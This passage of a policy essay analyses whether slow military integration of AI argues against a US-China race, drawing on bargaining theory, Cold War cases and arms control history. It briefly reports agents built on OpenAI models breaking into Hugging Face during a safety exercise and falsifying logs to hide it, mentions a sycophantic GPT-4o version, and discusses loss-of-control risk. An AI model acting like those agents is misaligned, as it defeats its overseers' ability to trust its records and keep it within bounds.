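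Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting in period t, and M₂(t) what the declining state could secure. B is the value of everything they have to divide, now and in future, and δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. The argument goes as follows:

1. The most that the rising state can hand over now is everything in the current period.
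2. It can also promise future benefits, but only up to B − M₁(t+1), because in the next period it could get M₁(t+1) by fighting and will never accept less.
3. If these two amounts together are worth less than M₂(t), the declining state does better by fighting now.

Rearranging this gives Powell's condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the shift in power within one period. The right side is the surplus that peace preserves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus. If the shift is smaller, the states can reach a peaceful deal, but they may still fail to do so for other reasons, such as misjudging each other's strength.

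In a hypothetical dispute worth 1 in total, with no discounting, the rising state could now get 0.35 by fighting and the declining state 0.55, so war would destroy the remaining 0.10. AI will eventually raise the rising state's share by 0.30, to 0.65. If the whole shift comes within a year, the declining state can expect no more than 0.35 next year, so it prefers to fight now for 0.55. If the shift is spread evenly over ten years, the rising state could get only 0.38 by fighting next year. That leaves up to 0.62 for the declining state, so peace is better for both. The same holds in each of the following years. With these numbers, a deal is possible as long as the shift takes at least three years.

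This is good support for the reply to the race argument. The same total change in power can cause a war if it is sudden and leave room for peace if it is slow, and slow integration is a reason to expect a slow change. However, the result depends on how fast power shifts compared with how fast governments can agree. The example assumes that governments can revise their bargain once a year. If they could do so every month, even the one-year shift would come in steps of only 0.025. In practice, the first strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate.

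Uses of AI that need little integration are a problem for this argument because they can give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, since a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, the bargain fails once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by about six percentage points and being struck first lowers it by the same amount. A sufficiently effective cyberattack on an enemy's radars and communications might shift the odds that much, even if the rest of the attacker's forces had barely changed.

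The commitment problem also weakens Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose the race. By then the United States would need a deal less and could break it more easily, so its promises would be least credible at that point. As Rendall and colleagues point out, Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

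Even if militaries integrate AI slowly, a state might still go to war to escape the expense of long-term deterrence. Most models of war count the losses from fighting but not the expense of keeping an army to deter an enemy. Powell shows that once this expense is included, a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence for ever. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ahead indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A long, slow competition in AI would give this worry more time to grow. But Eisenhower did not attack, even though he expected Soviet power to increase greatly. States often accept an unfavourable shift in power when the war that might prevent it looks terrible enough.

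### What leaders believe

All these calculations depend on the shift that leaders expect. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point central to his chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumes that economies, armed forces and governments will then need more than a few years to integrate it widely. But he thinks the risk of war depends less on the real pace of AI than on what decision-makers believe about it. The collection's editors describe this as a distinction between strategic reality and strategic perception. So even if Fearon is right that AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence, a leader may act on the belief that it will.

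The war Mueller worries about most is a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. It could involve missile strikes on data centres, sabotage of power supplies, cyberattacks on the models or the assassination of researchers. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 shows how desperate leaders can start a disastrous war because peace looks even worse to them. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel much the same if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

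He doesn't think such a war is likely, though. Leaders seldom take large risks knowingly, and deterrence has usually worked. China might not even want to slow American research. It could let American companies find the way to AGI, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. A Chinese government that believed in slow integration would have good reason to do this, because the first country to reach AGI would still have most of the work ahead of it.

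Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces if its rival is already nervous. He admits that the American government has little influence on expectations compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investment. The Pentagon could at least stop announcing models months before its staff can use them. A Chinese planner who believed the announcements would expect American power to grow much faster than the military's record of adopting AI justifies.

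Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt advantages by imagining two countries. One leads in militarily important AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. The country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but attacking may be the less harmful choice if AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage.

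This fits Powell's result. But the leader wants to keep its lead in both the gradual and the abrupt case, because AI is also useful for non-military purposes. Slow integration may therefore remove a reason to attack the leader without removing the leader's reason to race. The paper also describes an intermediate case, "spiky AI", in which systems are extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at others. Present AI looks most like this case, so a rival could reasonably expect cyber power to shift suddenly and other kinds of power to shift slowly.

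### Deterring AGI projects with sabotage

If a rival is likely to attack an AGI project anyway, states might use the threat of attack to deter such projects. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, compares the idea to mutually assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any project that was about to produce a destabilising superintelligence. Since everyone would expect the sabotage, nobody would gain by starting such a project.

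One attraction of the proposal is that the weaker side doesn't have to race, because it only needs to be able to stop the leader. The three authors fear that without such a restraint, officials who think a rival is about to win might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of their own AI. Officials may take risks they would otherwise reject if they think the only alternative is defeat.

The main objection is that the threat may not be credible. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Training a model looks like ordinary computing until late in the process, and perhaps throughout. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than missiles, but nobody knows whether they would work. Mueller argues that an attack small enough to hide will probably do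 limited damage, while one large enough to stop a national AI programme could start a much bigger war.

Rendall and colleagues do think a state might risk attacking a rival's data centres if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis over a smaller change in the balance of power than a superintelligence might bring. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when everyone expects a fast and decisive advantage. If leaders expect integration to take ten years, they have little reason to bomb a data centre this year, and their rivals know it. That is good for peace, but it also means that the threat of sabotage can't deter a slow race.

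The threat could also fail because the two sides have unequal amounts to lose. A state that is far behind may gladly lose its own data centres if the leader loses more valuable ones, so it might attack even if the leader had no plan to build a superintelligence.

### Two Cold War cases

Cold War leaders twice reacted strongly to an advantage their rival did not have, once mostly by building up weapons and once mostly by refusing to make a deal.

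After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In early 1960 American intelligence forecast well over 100 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was in fact ahead of the Soviet Union, which probably had fewer than ten.

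Correcting the estimate did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union then built up too, and by about 1970 it had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. The mistaken fear of a gap wasn't the only cause of this arms race, since Eisenhower had begun both missile programmes and the Air Force wanted even more missiles than it got, but it made a large American force much easier to justify.

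In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Some Soviet officials feared that the shield would let the United States strike first and then stop whatever missiles survived. Others, including prominent scientists, thought decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply, and they were right about the technology of the time. The United States spent about $30 billion over ten years and never deployed the shield.

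The Soviet government approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons in 1985, though much of it continued older projects. In 1987 it launched Polyus, a mock-up of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit. Estimates of total Soviet military spending show no corresponding jump after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), so the popular story that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is doubtful. Soviet spending is therefore weak evidence that fear of a future advantage drives a race.

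SDI had a clearer effect on diplomacy. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused, even though nobody could have built the shield for many years. Early the next year Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and they signed it in December 1987. He had several reasons, including a weak economy, but it surely helped that his advisers thought the Soviet Union could counter any shield.

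These cases fit Mueller's view that beliefs matter more than the true pace of a technology. They also suggest that a long delay doesn't calm people by itself. Gorbachev knew that SDI was years away and still let it block the agreement at Reykjavik. The belief that the Soviet Union could respond seems to have helped more. For AI, telling leaders that integration is slow may therefore not be enough. They may also need reason to think that they could use the time to catch up or protect themselves.

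Both cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for their exaggerated fears. American scientists also raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany was nowhere near success, but the bomb worked and its military effect was immediate. A government that dismissed every such fear would eventually make a terrible mistake.

False beliefs about a rival's AI may also be harder to correct than false beliefs about its missiles. Satellite photographs could show that a country had few missile sites, but a photograph of a data centre won't show how good the models inside are or how many military units can use them.

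### What American and Chinese leaders say they expect

In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed that the United States was leading China and everyone else. His administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

But President Trump's officials have often meant something other than a race to AGI. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack" and not on China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. The administration has also loosened export controls so that Nvidia can sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions, which a government would hardly do if it expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world.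 Under President Biden, by contrast, several senior officials worried about a sudden and decisive advantage, and they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips.

Chinese leaders describe AI mainly as a tool for economic growth. The state's main economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for them.

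Public statements are imperfect evidence, because a government racing in secret would have good reason to talk about factories and economic growth. But China's spending and its handling of computing power are consistent with its statements. None of these American or Chinese speakers gives a date by which they expect AI to change the military balance. This is a serious gap in the case against racing, which depends on leaders expecting the change to be slow.

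### Whether race talk fulfils itself

In a stag hunt, talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. If American leaders keep saying that they are racing, Chinese leaders may decide that the chance of this being true is high enough that they should race too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, calls the story of a race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" for this reason. He argues that people connected with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of it.

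Some of those people have had something to gain. According to Transformer, which cites The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. But the fear had some basis, since it grew after the Chinese government announced that year that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

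Leicht explains how a prediction can also change policy at home, using the claim that national security agencies will inevitably take charge of AI. AI companies may repeat this claim because military contracts would protect them from new competitors, and safety advocates may repeat it because a Republican government is more willing to regulate a weapon than a consumer product. Other people then adapt their proposals to the policy they expect, until so much money and effort has gone into it that it happens. He adds that the change is hard to undo because classified information stays classified and the Pentagon doesn't like to give up a budget.

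In March 2025, Leicht noted that the American military had few contracts with the leading AI companies. Within months the Pentagon had signed contracts with four of them, and it later opened its most highly classified networks to more companies. Leicht had warned that talk could lead to this, but these events don't prove that it did. The models also became far more useful to soldiers in that time, and armed forces would have wanted them anyway.

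The evidence that race talk has changed China is weaker. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it describes pressure that could start a race. Americans had been talking about an AI race with China for almost nine years when Beijing published its latest Five-Year Plan, yet the plan mentioned AGI only in one cautious phrase. If talk of a race is self-fulfilling, its effect has so far been slow, and greater in Washington than in Beijing.

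## Slow integration as a reason to race for adoption

Several critics of the race to AGI still want the United States to race China to adopt AI, since a new model adds little to a country's power until its armed forces and companies use it. They agree with opponents of racing that adoption is slow, but they take this as a reason to hurry, because if every military is slow, one that becomes somewhat faster can get well ahead.

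The table uses the S-curve model from earlier to estimate the widest gap in adoption between two armed forces, depending on how long each takes to go from 10 to 90 percent.

| Time to spread | Both get the AI at once | The first country gets it 8 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 10 years | 0 points | 7 points |
| Both take 3 years | 0 points | 24 points |
| First country takes 3 years, rival takes 10 | 61 points | 67 points |

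In the last row, faster adoption produces almost the whole gap, and the eight-month lab lead adds only 6 points. A country that took ten years to adopt AI would fall about 55 points behind a rival that took three, even if it got the AI eight months earlier. The model still treats AI as a fixed product, and nobody has shown that a large military could adopt it in three years. But with leads as short as they are now, faster adoption looks like the better way to gain an advantage.

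### Who wants to race for adoption

Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, makes this case with Lauren Kahn in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay. They want the United States to treat its competition with China as a marathon, because a sprint needs a finish line and researchers can't agree on what AGI is. Their example is the modern combustion engine. A German engineer invented it in 1876, but companies in many countries made fortunes from cars, and the most prominent early leader, Ford, was an American company that came to dominate through better production rather than better engines.

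The essay's assessment of AI models is out of date. Horowitz and Kahn wrote it shortly after the release of GPT-5, which looked to them like an ordinary advance, and they said the best models' reasoning was still shallow. The models of 2026 are far more capable, at least in fields such as hacking. However, the point about engines would hold even if AGI were close.

Horowitz and Kahn don't want Washington to give up on AGI, but say pursuing it must not come at the expense of adoption. They support more spending on research and electricity, which would help with both present and future AI. They also want the government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its data and computers, and spend billions of dollars on procurement over the next few years, especially at the Pentagon. They cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI pilot projects never reached production, and hope successful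 government projects would encourage companies to follow.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI that someone will win in the next few years. It proposes an "AI diffusion marathon" instead, and mostly discusses how the United States should carry out a national strategy for spreading AI.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe five races with China rather than choosing between the frontier and adoption. Countries compete to innovate, to bring AI into their security agencies, to bring it into their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid.

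Kahl and Mitre want the government to make sure that frontier AI companies have enough computing power, talent and energy, and to protect their laboratories from spies. They also want national security agencies to develop AI tools with the companies, and complain that these agencies don't get early access to new models. They think China's system for combining civilian and military work gives it an advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

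Scharre calls the contest an adoption competition. He told Rodriguez that having a technology first, or even having the best version, matters less than working out how to use it, as armies had to with tanks and aeroplanes. In his view, the United States has the advantage in chips and talent, but bureaucracy holds it back. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he writes that the country must speed up adoption, give its forces the best AI available and keep that AI under human control.

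Doubting that AGI is a finishing line has not led these writers to reject export controls, even though the Biden administration's controls owed much to the fear of a sudden AGI advantage. Kahl and Mitre want strict enforcement, and Horowitz and Kahn make no recommendation. A month before Horowitz and Kahn's essay, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, complained that the recent loosening of controls would help China's army adopt AI.

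That complaint makes sense because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a later essay in Foreign Affairs, Kahl argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, but he still considers computing power the most significant American advantage. By his figures, American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, which lets the American companies serve far more users. So chip controls could slow China's adoption even if they did little to keep its best models behind America's. The controls would slow adoption less where small models on cheap chips are enough, as in Ukraine's drones.

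### Reaching the frontier early to start early

Supporters of racing to AGI can also argue that slow integration is a reason to hurry. If armed forces need ten years to absorb AGI, they should get it as soon as possible, because each year of delay in developing it also delays when they will be ready to use it.

This works only if integration has to wait for AGI. Suppose a leader reaches AGI at the start of 2030, its rival reaches it a year later, and each needs ten years of work to integrate it. Some of that work, such as organising data, certifying networks and training staff, may be possible with present models. Suppose both could begin this part at the start of 2027 and must finish it before doing the rest.

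| Work possible before AGI | Leader waits for AGI | Leader prepares now | Rival prepares now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 1 year | 2040 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 3 years | 2040 | 2037 | 2038 |
| 7 years | 2040 | 2037 | 2037 |

If no integration work can begin before AGI arrives, the leader finishes a year ahead. But if more than a year of the work can be done beforehand, a rival that prepares will beat a leader that waits. If preparation takes seven years, the leader gains nothing from having AGI a year earlier, even if it prepares too, because it couldn't use AGI until its forces were ready.

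The military record suggests that much of the work can start now. Maven began with computer vision and added Claude years later without anyone rebuilding the whole system. Plumb and Horowitz describe CJADC2, a Pentagon programme that gives command centres software for combining and acting on large amounts of data. It reached a basic working version in 18 months, and the Pentagon deployed it globally six months later. Plumb used to run the office that led this work, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the programme began with the AI available at the time.

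Some integration work probably does have to wait for more advanced AI. Scharre explained to Rodriguez that armies have squads, platoons and companies because one person can't give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. A force with software that could coordinate 10,000 drones might need a very different structure, and armed forces can't learn much about that structure from today's drones, because people steer most of them one at a time. A force that reorganises around today's AI might also have to undo the changes later.

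Horowitz himself said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that it isn't clear whether the national security benefits of AI rise steadily as it advances. If most of the benefits come only with AGI, the case for reaching it early is stronger. Even then, armed forces could prepare their data and networks now, and reaching AGI first would gain a state only as much time as its lead, which is currently a matter of months.

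### The dangers of each race

The main danger in a race to the frontier is that a laboratory builds a very capable system before anyone knows how to make it safe. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. This may result in a bad consumer product today, but it could cause a catastrophe with more capable systems.

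Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments can easily misjudge one another's capabilities, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Slow integration weakens this argument because, even after one country reached AGI, its rivals wouldn't know how soon its armed forces could use it, so the uncertainty could last for years.

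A race to adopt puts less advanced AI into weapons and headquarters before people have tested it properly. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives an example of this kind of haste from the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members in April 2000.

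Slow procurement does not prevent such mistakes. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. A military can be slow overall and still rush safety testing. That risk has probably grown since Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office in 2025.

Even a human operator may not catch the errors. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were supervising it both times, but according to CNAS, automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how it worked. Scharre also mentioned to Rodriguez the fatal accidents of Tesla drivers who trusted the car's autopilot too much. Horowitz and Kahn want government staff to be trained about automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate AI systems are. But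 training can't give commanders more time, and people will have less time to check each task as AI takes on more of them.

War could also escalate faster. If one side lets machines choose targets because they react faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines often choose badly. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where trading programs have driven prices down within moments. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too far, but no authority can halt a war in the same way.

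Ranking the two races by danger alone is hard without some view of how likely AI is to escape human control. A dangerous frontier system could harm people everywhere, including in countries that never joined the race. A faulty weapon usually harms people near it, and its owner can withdraw it, though it could also help start a war between nuclear powers. Militaries also have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, because they may lose the use of unreliable ones. After the second Patriot accident, American forces effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

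Careful testing can help a country win a race for adoption. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) proposes judging countries by their net benefits from AI, meaning the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that adopts AI quickly but has many accidents could lose to a slower one. A race to the frontier rewards careful testing less, because the prize is supposed to go to whoever arrives first.

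Plumb and Horowitz go further and argue that a military can adopt AI quickly and still use it responsibly. Scharre agrees that ethics policies aren't holding the Pentagon back. They are probably right about much of the delay, but testing and security certification are also slow, and some of that time is spent finding faults. A government in a hurry may not be able to tell useful checks from useless ones.

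The two races can also make each other worse. Hegseth's rule that the forces should get new models within 30 days leaves little time to find flaws that a company missed in its rush to release them. Military contracts give companies more money and another reason to stay ahead.

### If adoption speeds up

A successful race for adoption would weaken the argument against racing to the frontier. If both countries cut the time AI takes to spread through their forces from ten years to three, the same laboratory lead would produce a gap between their forces more than three times as wide. Each country would then have more to gain from reaching the next breakthrough first. Power could also shift more suddenly, which makes a peaceful bargain harder to reach.

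Horowitz and Kahn don't discuss this, but they have a partial answer. They think AI will keep improving in many steps and that no country will be able to stop others from innovating. If so, no single breakthrough would be decisive, however quickly armed forces adopted it. Even so, a temporary gap could matter in a war.

Kahl and Mitre don't discuss it either, but this is less of a problem for them because they want to lead at the frontier anyway, and faster adoption would make that lead more valuable. They suspect that being first may not be decisive as the best models become easier to get, but that suspicion doesn't depend on slow adoption.

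Modest success in speeding up adoption would change little. If reform cut the time AI takes to spread through the military from ten years to eight, the gap from an eight-month lead would grow only from 7 points to 9. Scharre, who wants faster adoption, still expects AI to transform warfare over decades. For now, Americans can push for faster adoption without much risk of making the frontier race worthwhile.

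The case for racing also depends on how quickly China adopts AI. Horowitz and Kahn say that China is deploying robots faster than the United States and wants widespread adoption of AI across particular industries by 2027. Those are civilian uses, and its military may be much slower. But if China's military did adopt AI quickly, a Chinese lead in frontier AI would become dangerous sooner, and the United States would have more reason to prevent one, even if its own forces were slow to adopt AI.

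## Whether delay gives states more time to agree

Opponents of racing also argue that if militaries take years to put a new AI capability to use, rivals have that time to agree on limits before either gains a usable advantage. How much the delay helps depends on what the rivals want to limit and how fast they can negotiate.

### Three clocks

AI research, military integration and diplomacy move at different speeds. Companies release a more capable frontier model every few months. Armed forces take months to put a model into software they already use, and probably about ten years to build new kinds of units around it. Arms control talks vary widely in length. The first American and Soviet strategic arms agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 12 years to draft and then more than four years to enter into force.

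The S-curve model used earlier shows how much these speeds matter. Suppose talks about some military use of AI begin when 10 percent of each force has it, and adoption takes ten years to reach 90 percent. Talks lasting two and a half years would end with a quarter of each force equipped, and talks lasting 12 years would end with 96 percent equipped. If adoption took one year instead of ten, even the shorter talks would end too late, with nearly all of each force equipped.

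Slow military adoption gives negotiators extra time only for dangers that begin with military use, and some begin much earlier. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. No army was involved, so an agreement to prevent accidents like this has to take effect before a company trains or tests its next model, however long armed forces take to adopt it.

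Slow military procurement would not delay misuse by individuals and small groups either, because they don't go through it. Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, thinks a greater danger is that it could help them make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

| Danger | What it takes to begin | Extra time from slow integration |
|---|---|---|
| New drone forces | Factories, training and doctrine | Years |
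| AI that proposes targets | New software on existing networks | Little, since armies already use it |
| Cyberattack by a state | A small team with a capable model | Days to months |
| Misuse by small groups | Access to a capable model | None |
| Loss of control | Training or testing in a laboratory | None |

### Why an early agreement is easier

Few people in an armed force will defend a weapon that the force has not yet adopted. The Pentagon would find it very hard to give up Maven now that all its combatant commands use it. Giving up fully autonomous drone swarms would be much easier, because no officer has built a career on commanding them.

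Cheating also gains a state less when integration is slow. A state that secretly breaks an agreement gets a head start equal to the time its rival takes to find out. In the S-curve model, a two-year head start gives the cheater a modest advantage if the technology takes ten years to spread, but an overwhelming one if it takes one year. So governments can tolerate slower and less certain inspection when the forbidden weapon takes a long time to build.

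Even if both sides kept to a ban on fielding military AI, they would still have their models and engineers, so either could break out of the agreement in a crisis. A state that expected to be much stronger later would also face a commitment problem, because its rival might not trust it to keep its promises once it was stronger.

### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and deeply integrated into the institutions that use them. A program that finds tanks in satellite images may differ very little from one that counts lorries for an economist. Inspectors checking a rival's compliance with a limit on the first would need access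 to its military networks and its companies' systems, which would reveal military and commercial secrets. Most governments would rather have no agreement than let a rival see that much.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance and shut non-members out of valuable markets.

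The commercial incentives are plausible, but a watermark identifies a system only if its owner wants it identified. A state that wanted to cheat could download an open model and leave the watermark off. Separate hardware would be harder to fake, but armed forces have been moving away from separate systems. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal runs on commercial models, and China's army buys systems built on DeepSeek's models.

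The spread of civilian AI is a problem for the idea that slow military adoption gives states more time to agree. It continues while armed forces reorganise, and each year it probably becomes harder to tell military AI from civilian AI. Even if drone swarms take ten years to transform war, a ban on them could become impossible to verify much sooner.

Slow military adoption gives states more time to agree on limits on how armies use AI. But these may be harder to verify than limits on training the largest models, because training takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Training limits have to keep up with AI research, so slow adoption doesn't give states more time to agree on them.

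### Blinding lasers and multiple warheads

Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of banning laser weapons that blind people at a Red Cross conference in 1986. At another conference in October 1995, governments adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. They acted only just in time, because a Chinese company had offered such a weapon at arms fairs that spring and the United States was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban only weeks before the 1995 conference. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, and no army has fielded blinding lasers widely.

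The ban on blinding lasers took nine years, and it might have failed if armies had adopted the weapons in five. It also succeeded because armies had little need for them, the public found them horrifying, and the protocol still allowed more useful lasers, including rangefinders and those that guide bombs. Governments accepted a protocol without inspections because a cheater would gain so little. AI as a whole is far too useful for a ban like this, although a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons might be similar.

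Governments acted too late on missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968, and its arms talks with the Soviet Union opened 15 months later. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that suited itself. The Americans wanted to ban testing, which the Soviets had not yet begun, and asked for on-site inspections. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The first American missiles of this kind entered service that June.

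The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking it. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. These were larger than American missiles and could carry more warheads, and Americans came to fear an attack on their own missile silos. The United States never ratified the second arms treaty of the 1970s, and it ratified no other limit on these warheads until the 1990s. A treaty from that decade to remove them from land-based missiles never took effect.

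The best opportunity for a ban came before the tests. Other countries could observe a flight test, but a satellite photograph of a silo could not show how many warheads the missile carried. Almost two years passed between the first American test and the first deployment, but the delay did little to help negotiators because the United States already had a weapon it did not want to give up. For AI, the equivalent of the first test may be training a capable model, long before any military unit uses it.

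### Whether a faster race would be steadier

Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years and thinks the uncertain time before it is more dangerous than a faster and more open race. In the open race she describes, governments can follow one another's test results and the scale of one another's training. She suggests they could check these by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use.

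She also expects AGI to help prevent wars by simulating crises. Before a blockade, for example, leaders could use a simulation to estimate how the other side would probably interpret it. Governments and companies would keep their own simulators but agree on common formats and tests, so that rivals might at least start from similar forecasts.

Her historical evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so several of these crises came after both sides had the technology. By the Cuban missile crisis, the United States also knew that the missile gap did not exist. Having nuclear weapons had not made the two sides' intentions clear, and having AGI might not make states' intentions clear either.

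Brundage thinks speed is the danger, and he cites the companies' own behaviour as evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a release for many months. He accepts that companies may have become better at testing, but if that fully explained the shorter testing periods, fewer known faults should have reached the public. Yet OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

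He adds that the companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated government hackers. If a country hurries to build a model it can't protect, its rival may steal a copy.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period before AGI is nearly over, and racing could shorten it only slightly. On Kreps's timeline, a race that halved the wait would still leave seven to 15 years of ambiguity.

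Most of the stability in her proposal comes from openness, which governments could try without going faster. She admits that openness is difficult, because a state that discloses its progress to a secretive rival puts itself at a disadvantage. Racing makes this harder, since it gives both sides more to hide. So her argument is a good reason for states to be more open, but not for them to go faster.

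### If the advantage would be fast and decisive

The case for using the window would be weaker if armed forces could turn superintelligence into power at once. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states should prefer to cooperate even then. They accept two assumptions that supporters of racing make. One is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They then describe three dangers that follow:

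1. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this risk only if the rival did not understand the threat, could not detect the project or believed it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumptions, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third means that the racing state might lose.
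2. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. A decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, which is also when the risk of losing control is highest in theory.
3. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have unprecedented power at home. A democracy that raced to protect itself might not stay one.

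A state must avoid all three dangers to win. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if neither side races. Suppose it gets the 4 only if it avoids every danger, and otherwise gets 0. If it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three is 51 percent, so racing alone is worth about 2. Racing alone would beat mutual restraint only if the chance of avoiding each danger were above about 91 percent.

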